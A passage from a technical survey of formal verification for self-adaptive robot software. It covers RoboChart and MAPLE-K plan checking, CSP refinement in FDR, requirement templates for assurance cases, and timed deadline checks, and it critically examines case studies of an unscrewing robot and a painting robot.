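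Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed function, so in principle it can go into the model as it is. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, extended RoboChart to include neural networks, representing each node as a process. As with the underwater vehicle's safety monitor, they could not use FDR because the model involves real numbers, so they used Isabelle together with Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to compare a network with a conventional controller. A network that kept learning during operation would presumably need a new proof whenever its weights changed.

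Leaving out the plan's content makes the model much smaller. A plan is then just an item that one component passes to the next. This kind of model suits the four requirements that Yan and colleagues set for the unscrewing robot, because none of them refers to a plan's content.

The formal justification is data independence. If a component only stores plans and passes them on, its behaviour does not depend on what they contain. Göthel and colleagues use results that let an engineer replace an unlimited set of values with a small finite one when this holds. It does not hold for a component that inspects the plan, but control abstraction can restore it by replacing the inspection with an internal choice between accepting and rejecting the plan.

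### The MAPLE-K pattern

Baxter and colleagues describe the adaptation loop in RoboArch, a textual language for describing the layers of a robot's software. A tool then translates the description into a RoboChart sketch. In their example, a TurtleBot with a partly blocked lidar adapts by spinning as it drives, so that the clear part of the sensor sweeps over the hidden area. The RoboArch text declares a layer called Adaptation, with lidar data as input and spin instructions as output. For each step of the loop except Execute, the text can also list the variables that the step may write to the shared knowledge.

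The translation produces one state machine for each of the five steps and one for Knowledge. These events link them:

| Sender | Event | Receiver | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed system | *lidarData* | Monitor | A new scan has arrived |
| Monitor | *processedData* | Analyse | The data are ready for analysis |
| Analyse | *anomalyFound* | Plan | The robot needs a plan |
| Plan | *planningCompleted* | Legitimate | A plan is ready for checking |
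| Legitimate | *planRejected* | Plan | The robot needs a different plan |
| Legitimate | *planAccepted* | Execute | The plan may go ahead |
| Execute | *spinConfig* | Managed system | Spin in this way |

A receiver may have its own name for an event; Legitimate, for instance, receives *planningCompleted* as *verifyPlan*. The machines also share variables that hold the scans, the analysis and the plan. The Knowledge machine can send these values to the managed system, which may use them for a further check.

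Legitimate begins in a state called Initialise, which leaves room for any setting up, and moves on to WaitForSignal. When *verifyPlan* arrives, it enters PerformVerification. The developer supplies the actual checks for this state, and their verdict goes into a Boolean variable, *planLegitimated*. If the variable is true, the machine sends *planAccepted*, and otherwise *planRejected*. Either way, it returns to WaitForSignal. Without the plan's content and the initial set-up, the machine reduces to one line of CSP:

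`LEG = verifyPlan → ((planAccepted → LEG) ⊓ (planRejected → LEG))`

The choice is internal because neither Plan nor Execute can influence the verdict. So the checker NO, which rejects every plan, refines LEG once the event names match. Any requirement that the loop with LEG meets by refinement therefore also holds for a robot whose Legitimate step rejects every plan, which limits what a proof about the loop alone can show. The TurtleBot software has a default safe plan to use after a rejection, but a proof that the robot eventually adapts would have to include that plan and the checks.

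RoboArch has three well-formedness rules for the pattern:

- **MK1:** Only a planning layer or a generic layer may use it. The loop belongs above the managed system, and planning is the topmost of RoboArch's standard layers. The generic layer allows for simpler designs that have only a loop and a managed system.
- **MK2:** The layer must contain at least one of Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute, so that something handles its inputs and outputs.
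- **MK3:** A layer with a Legitimate step must also have Plan and Execute, because the step needs a plan to judge and somewhere to send the result.

A tool can check these rules from the text of the description, without exploring any behaviour. They allow a layer to omit Monitor, in which case it analyses raw data, or Legitimate, in which case it is ordinary MAPE-K. A planning layer that contains only a Monitor also satisfies all three rules, although it could never adapt anything.

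In the parallel version of the loop, where anomalies can overlap, Plan may respond to a new anomaly and ignore the verdict on the plan it has already sent for checking. But an acceptance goes straight to Execute, so an old plan could start after Plan has abandoned it. If Execute reads the plan from the shared variables, Plan might even overwrite it between the check and the execution, and the robot would carry out an unchecked plan. The developer has to rule this out when filling in the machines. A model checker can find the fault only if the model distinguishes at least two plans, so it would miss the fault in a model that leaves out the plans' content.

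In the sequential version, the events of one machine trigger the next. This avoids such overlaps and lets an engineer reason about each machine separately, but the response to a new anomaly may be delayed. Baxter and colleagues think this version may be sufficient for simpler systems.

They allow neural networks in Analyse and Plan, which can make the robot more adaptable there, but not in Legitimate, because they say such networks cannot always ensure compliance with safety requirements. They also allow a further loop to adapt the planner, but nothing may adapt Legitimate. This makes sense for verification, because the planner can be treated as an arbitrary choice as long as the fixed checker catches its bad plans. *MAPE-KV*, a proposal for robot swarms, similarly puts a verification gate written in the proof language Lean 4 between planning and execution.

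Despite the ban, neural networks can still affect Legitimate, because it may use the results of Analyse as supporting data. If a neural network in Analyse misses an obstacle, a conventional checker may approve a plan that drives the robot into it. Conventional programs can also be unsafe, so the checks in PerformVerification must be verified too.

The robot can change only what the output type can express. A TurtleBot plan is a sequence of spin commands, each with an angular velocity and a duration, together with a period for the sequence. A planner cannot use this format to switch the robot to a different sensor. Baxter and colleagues assume that the managed system can already adapt, and they had to extend theirs to accept spin commands. A new kind of adaptation would require a similar extension and a new model, and earlier proofs would not cover it.

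### Changing settings in Timed CSP

In *Modular Design and Verification of Distributed Adaptive Real-Time Systems*, Göthel and Bartels (2015) separate adaptation from ordinary work by dividing the data into functional data, which a component works on, and control data, the settings that govern how it works. Only an adaptation component may change the control data. They wrote the pattern in Timed CSP, which extends CSP with operators for the passage of time.

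The adaptation component acts at regular intervals, when another component reports a change, or when a timer runs out. It reads both kinds of data and, if it has to adapt, spends some time planning and then sends new settings. In outline, the last part looks like this:

`ADAPT = WAIT(t); (⊓ c∈CD · setControlData.c → NOTIFY)`

WAIT(t) lets t time units pass, and NOTIFY informs other components and returns to the start. The plan is also an arbitrary choice from a fixed set of settings, CD. In a more detailed model, a function computes the setting from the current data.

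The benefit of the separation is that an engineer can add detail to one side at a time. Let FC and AC be the abstract functional and adaptation components, and FC′ and AC′ the detailed ones. Then

`FC ∥ AC  ⊑FD  FC ∥ AC′  ⊑FD  FC′ ∥ AC′`

and the same holds by way of FC′ ∥ AC. A requirement that holds for a detailed adaptation component beside a crude functional one therefore still holds when the engineer fills in the functional one.

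Göthel and Bartels tried this on a light dimmer with a daylight sensor. The dimmer had to meet three requirements: consecutive automatic settings must differ, at least 4 time units must separate them, and the light level may change by at most two steps at once. None of these held in the most abstract model. The 4-unit gap held once they added detail to the adaptation components. The other two also needed a detailed model of the dimmer's ordinary operation, although all three were supposed to be about adaptation. Separating adaptation from ordinary operation therefore saved less work than one might hope, but the sensor's functional component could stay abstract.

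The result also depends on the model's assumption that button presses and changes of daylight come at least one time unit apart. Without it, somebody could keep pressing buttons while a new automatic setting was pending, and the two-step limit might not hold.

Adaptation here means selecting a value from CD, so the pattern does not cover a robot that adds a component or rewrites its functional code. A setting outside CD would break the chain of refinements, because AC′ could do something that AC does not allow. The engineer would have to enlarge CD and repeat every proof that relied on the old set.

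### Replacing whole processes in Adaptive CSP

Borda and colleagues wanted to replace behaviour as well as settings. Their language, Adaptive CSP, adds named locations to CSP. RA⟨P⟩ is a location called RA that currently runs the process P, and RA!Q.R sends it the process Q as a replacement and then continues as R. Their example is an art gallery where visitors may enter a restoration area only if a guard is in the corridor outside. In simplified notation, the adaptation procedure for the door is:

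`DOOR = guardIn → RA!OPEN.DOOR □ guardOut → RA!CLOSED.DOOR`

When the guard arrives, the procedure installs OPEN, which lets visitors in and out. When the guard leaves, the procedure installs CLOSED, which blocks movement in both directions. A second procedure keeps the guard in the corridor while any visitor is on that floor, so that nobody is locked in.

Replacing a process discards its current state, so the gallery model counts visitors in a separate process outside the location. A robot would need the same precaution. If it replaced its arm controller halfway through driving a screw, the new controller would have no record of the turns already made unless another component had stored them.

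FDR does not support sending processes from one place to another, so Borda and colleagues translate the model into ordinary CSP. The translation assigns a separate event to every process that the model could send. Each location becomes a process that any of these events can interrupt, after which the corresponding replacement takes over. They proved that the steps of the original and the translation match in both directions, so results about one apply to the other.

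The translation requires each location to have a unique name and at most one adaptation procedure, and it does not allow nested locations. A replacement process cannot send further replacements, which excludes robots that adapt their own adaptation logic. In practice, the notation describes a list of adaptations, although it looks open-ended.

To keep the search small, the designer checks each requirement against only part of the system. This part includes the components that the requirement names, the whole of any location that contains them, and every adaptation procedure that acts on those locations. For the restoration area, the part consisted of the area itself and the corridor. The simplified model had 27 states, and FDR verified it on a personal computer with 8 GB of memory. On the same machine, FDR ran out of memory when checking the model of the whole gallery.

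This shortcut is reasonable because the checks compared traces. The rest of the gallery can block a shared event, but it cannot add any forbidden sequence as long as it cannot perform the event alone. The same argument would not work for deadlock freedom, since a component elsewhere might permanently block the part under study. The evidence also comes from a single example.

If the system installs a process that was not on the list, the translated model has no event for it. The proof still holds for the old model but does not cover the new behaviour. The designer then has to translate and check the system again, though perhaps only for the requirements that involve the affected location.

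### Several loops at once

A robot may need one adaptation loop for its battery and another for blocked sensors, and the two could interfere with each other. In *Modeling and Analyzing MAPE-K Feedback Loops for Self-adaptation*, Arcaini, Riccobene and Scandurra (2015) used Abstract State Machines to look for such interference. A state in this formalism assigns values to named variables, and rules of the form "if this condition holds, make these updates" produce the next state. Rules that run in parallel make their updates in the same step, and the update is inconsistent if two rules give one variable different values. Each component is an agent with its own rules, and a loop may consist of rules from several agents.

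The case study by Arcaini and colleagues was a row of traffic cameras that form groups when a traffic jam spans several of them. One loop reorganises the groups as traffic changes, another responds when a neighbouring camera fails, and a third handles a camera's own failures. In an early version of the model, a camera that had already failed could receive the stop and start signals at the same time. One rule then set its state to "failed" while another set it to "master", the state of a camera that leads its own group. The team fixed this conflict by applying the first rule only to cameras that had not yet failed.

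Simulation revealed this fault when the right inputs happened to come up. The team also used the model checker NuSMV to search for inconsistent updates in general, and it found this fault and would have found any others in the model. The team then checked whether every rule could run and whether the model contained unnecessary variables or values. It did contain some, such as a record of whether each camera was subordinate to itself, which could never be true. Such leftovers make a model larger than necessary, but not wrong. However, the one conflict the team reported was between two rules of the same loop, so the case study does not show the method detecting interference between separate loops.

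The definition of conflict is also narrow, because it covers only loops that write to the same variable in the same step. Suppose a battery loop slows the robot's arm to save power, and a scheduling loop speeds it up one step later because the work is falling behind. The two could alternate forever without meeting the definition. An engineer would have to state a separate requirement to detect this, for example that the arm's speed eventually settles.

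Arcaini and colleagues let a loop change variables, start and stop agents, create new agents or give an existing agent a different program. But the model checker can cover only the rules in the specification, and the camera model has a fixed number of cameras. If a later software update added a fourth loop, the team would have to repeat the search for the combined model, because a new rule that writes to a camera's state could conflict with any existing rule that also writes to it.

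## Exhaustive model checking of untimed requirements

FDR searches CSP models as thoroughly as NuSMV searched the camera model. A person still has to write the requirement correctly, which is harder than running the search.

### How FDR decides a refinement

*FDR3*, by Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how the FDR tool compiles each process into a labelled transition system, a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are labelled with events, or with τ for internal steps. FDR stores the whole graph for a simple sequential process. In a parallel composition, the numbers of states multiply, so FDR saves memory by storing only the components' small graphs and a set of rules for combining their steps. It computes a joint transition only when the search needs it, which takes more time.

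The specification then goes through a further step called normalisation. Take this one:

`VAGUE = plan → accepted → VAGUE □ plan → rejected → VAGUE`

After ⟨plan⟩, VAGUE may be in either of two states, each of which allows only one verdict. An implementation may perform *rejected* at this point because one of the two states allows it, but FDR would wrongly report a violation if it compared the implementation only with the other state. FDR therefore merges the two states into a single node that allows both verdicts. In general, each node of the normalised graph represents all the states the specification could be in after some trace.

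Normalisation can take a lot of time and memory, because a specification with 20 states has more than a million possible sets of states. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (Laveaux, Groote and Willemse, 2019) notes that deciding refinement is PSPACE-hard, which means, roughly, that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, normalisation is usually manageable because most specifications are small.

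The search through pairs of states then proceeds in rounds. An internal step of the implementation changes only the implementation's half of a pair, while a visible event changes both halves. FDR drops the resulting pairs it has already visited, passes the rest to the next round, and stops when there are no new pairs.

For each new pair, FDR also records the pair it came from. Cocotec gives an example in which the specification requires *a* and *b* to alternate, but the implementation, after its first *a*, chooses internally between *b* and another *a*. In the third round, the search reaches a pair in which the implementation offers *a* and the specification allows only *b*. FDR follows its records back to the start and reports the path, which is *a* followed by the internal choice. No path to a fault has fewer steps, counting internal ones, but another may have fewer visible events. FDR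 does not search beyond a faulty pair, so the engineer may not find a second fault until the first is repaired.

The same search checks deadlock freedom, which is a form of refinement. To detect divergence, FDR must also look for cycles of internal steps, and Gibson-Robinson and colleagues found this cycle search difficult to split across several processor cores.

### How far the search can go

The largest test by Gibson-Robinson and colleagues was a puzzle with 19.8 billion states and 67 billion transitions. FDR needed a little over seven hours and almost 300 GB of storage on a 16-core server, and it ran at much the same speed after filling the main memory. Three other model checkers were up to three times faster on smaller problems, but none finished this one.

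State explosion quickly limits even searches of this size. At 7 billion states an hour, the fastest rate the team mentions, searching eleven components with ten states each could take about 14 hours, and adding a twelfth could extend that to about six days. Using all 16 cores made the search at most 15 times faster than using one, which allows for little more than one extra component in the same time. Cocotec now offers a version that runs on clusters of computers, but each extra ten-state component can still multiply the number of states by ten.

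Making the model smaller usually helps more. Roscoe, Gardiner and colleagues added techniques to FDR that replace part of a system with a smaller equivalent before combining it with the rest (*Hierarchical compression for model-checking CSP*). For some systems, this made it possible to check exponentially larger models, but parts that interact heavily probably compress badly.

A positive verdict also relies on the checker being correct, because FDR has no small trusted kernel like Isabelle's. Laveaux and colleagues found that two correctness theorems for a published method of faster refinement checking were false. Published refinement-checking algorithms can therefore be wrong, although this one was not FDR's own.

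### From an English sentence to an assurance case

A safety assessor who receives a page of FDR output will want to know which claim about the robot it supports. An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a broad claim, such as that a robot is acceptably safe, into narrower claims until each can rest on a piece of evidence. Safety standards commonly require one, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Yan and colleagues built a pipeline that connects claims about software to checks of a RoboChart model:

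1. An engineer enters the requirement in Kapture, a requirements tool made by the company D-RisQ, by filling in a sentence template. One template has the form "When … occurs, … shall also be seen." The blanks take the full names of RoboChart events, including the state machine they belong to and whether they are inputs or outputs. The engineer also links the requirement to a claim in the assurance case.
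2. A generator reads the exported requirement, selects a matching assertion template and copies the event names into it. There are nine requirement templates and eleven assertion templates, covering everything from deadlock freedom to deadlines and probabilities.
3. RoboTool translates the model and the assertion into CSP and calls FDR. If the assertion has no label, FDR checks it against both the untimed and the timed meaning of the model.
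4. A second program reads the result and attaches it to the linked claim, replacing any older result. An assertion that FDR checked in both versions counts as true only if both succeeded.

Every step after the first is automatic for requirements that go to FDR. The last step can prevent a common problem, in which somebody changes the model but the assurance case still cites a check of the old one. The pipeline attaches failures as well as successes, so reviewers of the case can see when a check has failed. It does not attach the counterexample, so the engineer has to open FDR to find out what went wrong.

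### The four checks of the unscrewing robot

The unscrewing robot is the largest of the four case studies by number of diagram elements, with 25 states and 35 transitions. Its builders described the architecture in RoboArch, translated it into RoboChart and then added the details of the application. The four requirements concern two of the six state machines in the adaptation loop:

| Requirement | State machine | Check |
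|---|---|---|
| The machine always responds with *image* when it receives *get_image* | Knowledge | Traces refinement, untimed |
| The state MakePlan is reachable | Plan | Reachability, untimed and timed |
| The machine is deadlock-free | Plan | Deadlock freedom, untimed and timed |
| The machine is divergence-free | Plan | Divergence freedom, untimed and timed |

Yan and colleagues print the four assertions but do not report whether any of them passed or how many states FDR explored. They report that the pipeline took 67 milliseconds to generate the assertions and 112 milliseconds to generate the evidence. For each of the other three case studies, they report at least one successful check. The unscrewing robot case study therefore shows that engineers can state such requirements for an adaptive robot and process them with the tools, but it provides no published evidence that the robot meets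 them.

Even four passing checks would not show how the machines behave together, because each check covers one machine on its own. If MakePlan is reachable in Plan, the planner can start planning once another component reports an anomaly, but the check doesn't show that Analyse ever reports one. Plan may also be deadlock-free alone and still deadlock when combined with its neighbours, as NARROW and NO did.

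The divergence check has a less obvious gap, which is that checking Plan alone misses an endless cycle of plans and rejections, the worrying case for a planner. Plan exchanges those events with another machine, so they are visible to FDR. The cycle therefore does not count as a divergence, just as it did not in WAIT. Only a check of the whole controller, with its internal communication hidden, could report the cycle as a divergence. RoboChart's assertion language allows such a check, but the number of states would be much larger.

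### What the untimed template admits

The requirement on Knowledge needs more attention, because its formal version differs from its English wording in both directions. With shortened event names, the template produces this specification:

`SPEC = CHAOS(Events) [| {get_image} |> (RUN({get_image}) /\ (image → SPEC))`

It has four ingredients. Yan and colleagues explain CHAOS and RUN, and the University of Oxford's *Defining Processes*, a page of the FDR manual, defines the two operators:

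- CHAOS(Events) can perform any events of the model in any order, and may stop at any point.
- The exception operator, `P [| A |> Q`, behaves like P until P performs an event from the set A. From then on it behaves like Q.
- RUN({get_image}), the same kind of process as in the reachability check, always offers *get_image* and nothing else.
- The interrupt operator, `P /\ Q`, behaves like P until Q performs an event. It then discards P and continues as Q.

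Until the first request, then, anything may happen. The event *get_image* triggers the exception and ends this freedom. After it, only two events are possible: another *get_image*, from RUN, or *image*, which interrupts RUN and returns the specification to the beginning. In the traces model, the whole specification therefore comes down to two states:

`FREE = get_image → ASKED □ (any other event) → FREE`

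`ASKED = get_image → ASKED □ image → FREE`

We can now determine which traces it admits. In the table below, *store* is an invented event in which Knowledge takes in new data.

| Trace | Admitted? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨get_image⟩ | Yes | Knowledge never answers |
| ⟨get_image, get_image, get_image⟩ | Yes | It accepts requests and ignores them all |
| ⟨get_image, get_image, image⟩ | Yes | One answer serves two requests |
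| ⟨image, image⟩ | Yes | It sends images nobody requested |
| ⟨store, get_image, image⟩ | Yes | It takes in data, then answers a request |
| ⟨get_image, store, image⟩ | No | It takes in data before it answers |

The first two rows show that, as with the chemical detector's flag, the check could succeed even if Knowledge never responded. The other three requirements would not expose this fault because they concern Plan.

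The last row shows the opposite problem. FDR rejects the model if new camera data can arrive as a visible event between the request and the reply, although most engineers would probably consider this behaviour correct. The specification also accepts any value with *image*, so a reply containing an hour-old picture of a different laptop would satisfy it.

Yan and colleagues describe the template inconsistently. When they introduce the sentence form, they say that the second event must eventually follow the first, which is stronger than what FDR checks. When they discuss limitations, they say that the CSP templates cannot express that one event immediately follows another, because the templates deal with eventual occurrence. But this template comes close to expressing that, since only repeated requests may come between the two events. Their operator-by-operator explanation is accurate. So is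 their appendix note that, in a variant for requirements that apply only in a particular state, the required event need not occur.

They also argue that the translation can't really be judged correct or incorrect, since Kapture's sentences had no formal meaning until the templates supplied one. This is a fair point about Kapture, but the requirement in the assurance case is still worded "shall always respond", and a reviewer who sees it beside a result of "true" is likely to believe it.

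A stronger check is possible. Yan and colleagues mention the failures model, which can detect silence, as future work. Rerunning the same specification in that model would not be enough, however. RUN always offers another *get_image*, so a Knowledge machine that finishes one answer before it accepts the next request would fail. The specification needs to make further requests optional:

`SPEC2 = CHAOS(Events) [| {get_image} |> OWED`

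`OWED = (image → SPEC2) □ (STOP ⊓ (get_image → OWED))`

If we treat all images as a single event, OWED may refuse another request but never refuses *image*. A successful stable-failures check against SPEC2, together with a proof that Knowledge is divergence-free, would show that Knowledge always becomes ready to send an image after a request, though delivery still depends on the receiving component.

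The false alarms are harder to remove. Hiding every event except *get_image* and *image* would stop *store* from interfering, but every model would then pass the traces check. This is because the template allows every possible sequence of those two events and restricts a model only by excluding other events.

### The painting robot

The template works better when an event carries a value and the wrong values remain visible. One of the other case studies is an industrial robot that gives paint particles an electric charge so that they coat a surface more evenly. The high voltage can cause sparks and set fire to the paint in the air. A controller therefore regulates the voltage, and Yan and colleagues checked four requirements on its software:

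- The actual voltage follows the set point, the desired voltage, during normal operation.
- The set point goes to 0 when somebody switches off the 24-volt power supply.
- The control signal that determines the output voltage also goes to 0 when the supply is off.
- The state for normal operation is reachable.

The model's diagram has 7 states and 10 transitions, fewer than the unscrewing robot's. One check in FDR, which seems from its name to concern the set point, covered 210,022 states and 4,674,325 transitions, or about 30,000 states for each state in the diagram. Much of the growth probably comes from combining variable values with the components' positions. The search was exhaustive and returned "true", so no sequence of inputs to this model can violate the specification.

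For the second requirement, the specification admits any behaviour until the power goes off. After that, the controller may not set a nonzero voltage until it has set 0. This guarantee is useful and would be hard to establish by testing for every possible sequence of inputs. But the specification returns to CHAOS once the set point reaches 0, so it also admits a controller that raises the voltage again while the power is still off. It also admits a controller that does nothing after the power fails. Both cases are plausible, since one of the hazards on the team's list is a set point that stays in force after a power failure.

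The second and third requirements can also conflict if the engineer applies the same template to both and leaves all events visible, because one specification then requires the set point to change before anything else happens and the other requires the control signal to change first. A controller that correctly sets both to 0, one after the other, will therefore fail one of the checks. The implementation's name in FDR's report, `mod_sys_setpoint`, suggests that the team hid the other outputs for that check. Hiding them would resolve the conflict, but the template does not include this step.

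The printed assertion for the set point is also odd, because after the first successful reaction it continues with the specification for the control signal instead of returning to its own beginning. This may just be a misprint, but if FDR ran the assertion as printed, it checked the set point only for the first power failure.

Yan and colleagues tested their generator by comparing its assertions with ones that experts had written by hand in earlier work on the same models. The verdicts matched in every case. This is good evidence that the generator fills in its templates correctly, but the comparison cannot reveal a mismatch between the English requirement and its formal version if the experts used the same pattern as the generator.

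### Temporal logic as an alternative

Many engineers would write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. NASA's requirements tool FRET translates restricted English into linear temporal logic, a version that describes single executions. According to Yan and colleagues, a FRET sentence has six fields: the scope in which the requirement applies, a condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. The requirement on Knowledge would come out roughly as

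`G (get_image → F image)`

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". This is much closer to the English sentence. Silence violates it, and *store* may occur before the reply.

Yan and colleagues defend CSP on the grounds that temporal logic has no direct counterpart to operators such as exception and interrupt. That is true of the operators, but it does not follow that temporal logic cannot express the requirement. With X for "from the next event on" and W for "until, if ever", the untimed template amounts to

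`G (get_image → X (get_image W image))`

This formula is shorter than the CSP version and arguably easier to check by eye, so the untimed template is not a strong argument for refinement.

CSP refinement has some advantages over linear temporal logic. Linear temporal logic describes what happens in an execution, whereas the failures model of CSP also records what a component is ready to do, which matters when several components have to agree on an event. Refinement also lets an engineer replace a component with a refinement of it and keep the results for the whole system, which a list of temporal formulas does not allow by itself. CSP is also practical for RoboChart because RoboTool already generates it.

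FRET has advantages that matter more early in a project. It works outside robotics, covers more timing patterns and has a large user community. It can check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements, and it draws interactive diagrams of what a sentence means. Such a diagram might have revealed that "shall always respond" permitted silence. However, FRET does not produce refinement checks or attach results to an assurance case. Another team used it in an assurance case for an inspection rover, but had to build some of the formal models by hand.

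The "eventually" formula may fail because in some execution the receiving component never accepts the image, and the engineer then has to add an assumption that rules this out. Like other liveness requirements, the formula sets no time limit. The pipeline can already send temporal formulas to the model checker PRISM, as it did for the mail robot, and it has a separate template for deadlines. Yan and colleagues regard FRET as complementary and suggest it as another way to enter temporal and probabilistic requirements.

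### Effort, scale and language models

In the experience of Yan and colleagues, entering one requirement in Kapture takes 5 to 10 minutes. They estimate that the pipeline then saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the assertion and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the assurance case. An expert working by hand without Kapture would thus need 4 to 12 minutes per requirement, about as long as with the pipeline, so the pipeline saves little or no time on a first check. It is more useful for engineers who do not know CSP, and for repeated checks of a changing model, where nobody has to remember which results are out of date.

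These results rest on twelve assertions across four case studies, including one assertion about an underwater vehicle that the team proved in Isabelle. The generator and the evidence program together took less than 0.7 seconds in every case on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory, but this excludes model checking, which takes longer as models grow. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are relatively small and do not represent industrial applications.

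Entering requirements is the remaining manual step, and language models are an obvious candidate for automating it. Yan and colleagues (2026) discuss four systems that use such models to translate English into temporal logic, including NL2CTL and nl2spec, which lets the user correct the translation of parts of a sentence. They judge all four to be only partially accurate and note that none produces CSP refinement checks. However, the systems date from 2023 to 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Yan and colleagues plan to connect language models to their own generator but have not yet reported results.

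A more accurate translator would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether the formula matches the intention. FDR can assist with this at almost no cost. Before checking the robot, the engineer can check a few tiny processes whose correct verdict is obvious:

`SPEC ⊑T get_image → STOP`

`SPEC ⊑T get_image → store → image → STOP`

The first describes a Knowledge machine that never answers, and it passes. The second describes one that stores some data and then answers, and it fails. Either result would have shown the engineer within seconds that the specification did not match the sentence.

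## Checking timed requirements

Checking that Knowledge answers a request within a time limit requires a model that includes time. In tock-CSP, a form of CSP, the event *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time, and traces record it like any other event. The trace ⟨get_image, tock, tock, image⟩ describes a reply that comes two time units after the request.

A missed deadline is then a finite trace with one more *tock* than the deadline allows, so FDR can check the requirement in the traces model. For example, if the image is due within two time units, ⟨get_image, tock, tock, tock⟩ violates the requirement.

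Ribeiro, Miyazawa and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling and Verification of Timed Robotic Controllers*, describe how FDR adds time to an untimed process. It turns *a* → P into

`X = a → P □ tock → X`

so the process can wait any number of units for *a*. This is reasonable for a sensor event, which comes when it comes. But if internal steps could wait in the same way, a planner that was ready to hand over a plan internally could put this off forever, and almost every deadline would fail. Timed models therefore assume maximal progress, which means that time cannot pass while an internal step is possible. An FDR function called `timed_priority` enforces this by giving internal steps precedence over *tock*. Visible events get no such precedence, because they also depend on the environment, which may not be ready.

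### Clocks, waits and deadlines in RoboChart

RoboChart has six timed constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `#C` | Reset clock C |
| `since(C)` | Time since the last reset of C |
| `sinceEntry(S)` | Time since the machine entered state S |
| `wait(d)` | Let d time units pass |
| `A <{d}` | Action A must finish within d units |
| `e <{d}` | Event e must trigger its transition within d units |

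Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate timed requirements with a robot that drives in a square. It moves straight ahead for 5 time units, turns for 2, and stops after four sides. Avoiding an obstacle takes 2 units, so the robot does this only if fewer than 3 units have passed since it started the current side. Otherwise the manoeuvre could run into the next turn.

Actions without a `wait` take no time, however much computation they involve. Time passes only during a `wait`, or while the machine is in a state where it can only respond to external events.

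A `wait` in a RoboChart model makes time pass. When a deadline expires, the CSP translation stops time by refusing *tock* until the action or event has happened. A deadline is therefore an assumption, which FDR does not test automatically. For example, the square-driving robot sends the event *stop* with a deadline of 0 because the modellers expect the hardware to accept it immediately.

A clock that counted upwards would have infinitely many values, which an exhaustive search can't handle. RoboChart allows clocks to be compared only with constants, so the translation can replace each comparison with a true-or-false variable and a small process that sets it at the right moment. Ribeiro and colleagues checked four models with and without time. Adding time increased the number of states FDR visited from 80 to 240 for a chemical detector and from 52 to 12,045 for a swarm algorithm, but no divergence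 check took more than five seconds. However, they had restricted the number types in three of the four models to the values 0 and 1, and they do not expect the method to scale to realistic data.

### The deadline template

The pipeline of Yan and colleagues has a template for deadlines, which they illustrate with the requirement that the chemical detector records an obstacle's location within one time unit. The event *obstacle* is the trigger and *odometer*, the reading of the distance travelled, is the target. Simplified, the specification is:

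`DL = (CHAOS(Events) [| {obstacle} |> SKIP); PENDING; DL`

`PENDING = (CHAOS(Events) /\ (WAIT(1); STOPU)) [| {odometer} |> SKIP`

The specification allows any event until an obstacle appears. In PENDING, any event may still occur, but WAIT(1) allows only one *tock* and is followed by STOPU, which refuses every event, including *tock*. Time then cannot pass until *odometer* occurs, which ends PENDING and returns the specification to its beginning.

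For the three events that matter, this amounts to a countdown:

`CALM = obstacle → DUE(1) □ odometer → CALM □ tock → CALM`

`DUE(n) = obstacle → DUE(n) □ odometer → CALM □ (n > 0 & tock → DUE(n−1))`

| Trace | Admitted? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨obstacle, tock, odometer⟩ | Yes | The reading comes just in time |
| ⟨obstacle, tock, tock⟩ | No | The reading is late |
| ⟨obstacle, tock, obstacle, odometer⟩ | Yes | One reading serves two obstacles |
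| ⟨obstacle, tock, obstacle, tock⟩ | No | The second obstacle does not extend the deadline |

A second obstacle during the countdown neither restarts it nor starts another. The first obstacle's deadline always expires first, so a reading that meets it also comes within one unit of the second obstacle. The template therefore guarantees a timely reading after every obstacle, as Yan and colleagues intend, but not a separate reading for each. If the trolley met two obstacles in quick succession, it could record one location for both and still pass the check.

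This template is better than the untimed one in two ways. A machine that never responds now fails the check if time keeps passing. The template also hides every event in the robot's model except the trigger, the target and *tock*, so other events don't cause false alarms.

The detector might still fail the check because the odometer hardware is slow. The reading comes from the hardware, so *odometer* is a visible event and maximal progress does not apply to it. If the machine only waits for the reading, FDR will find the trace ⟨obstacle, tock, tock⟩, in which two time units pass without one. The modeller can prevent this by putting a RoboChart deadline of 0 on the reading. The check then passes, but mostly because the model now assumes that the odometer responds promptly, so somebody has to test whether it does.

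None of the four case studies uses the deadline template. The timed checks on the unscrewing robot cover only reachability, deadlock and divergence, so a robot that passes them all may still take any amount of time to replan. Yan and colleagues note that other kinds of timed requirement may need their own templates. One example is a minimum gap between two events, like the 4 time units that Göthel and Bartels required between settings of their light dimmer.

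### A planner with five units to spare

The small planner from earlier needs only a few changes to include time. Suppose each attempt at a plan takes 2 tocks and checking takes no time:

`IDLE = anomaly → MAKE □ tock → IDLE`

`MAKE = tock → tock → plan → CHECK`

`CHECK = accepted → IDLE □ rejected → MAKE`

The process previously called WAIT is now IDLE, because WAIT(t) now means a delay. CHECK does not offer *tock*, so the verdict must occur before time can advance. The requirement is that *accepted* occurs within 5 tocks of *anomaly*.

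| Rejections | Tocks before acceptance | Within 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | No |

The system still meets the deadline if one plan is rejected, but misses it if two are. FDR would report the violation at the sixth *tock*, before the third plan is finished. With *plan* and *rejected* hidden, the counterexample contains only an anomaly followed by six tocks.

Hiding these two events produced a divergence in the untimed model, but it does not in the timed model, because every round of the loop contains two visible tocks. A planner whose plans are rejected forever therefore passes the divergence check on the timed model, and the fault is found only by checking the deadline.

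Limiting the planner to one retry lets the model meet the deadline again, as long as the modeller also decides what happens when the checker rejects the second plan. By then 4 tocks have passed. If the planner falls back on a default plan that the checker always accepts at once, *accepted* occurs after 4 tocks at the latest. If it instead calls a person with the event *help*, *accepted* may never occur, and the modeller has to change the requirement to "acceptance or a call for help within 5 tocks".

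The margin is thin. If checking took just 1 tock, each attempt would take 3, and a single rejection would push acceptance to 6.

### When time stops

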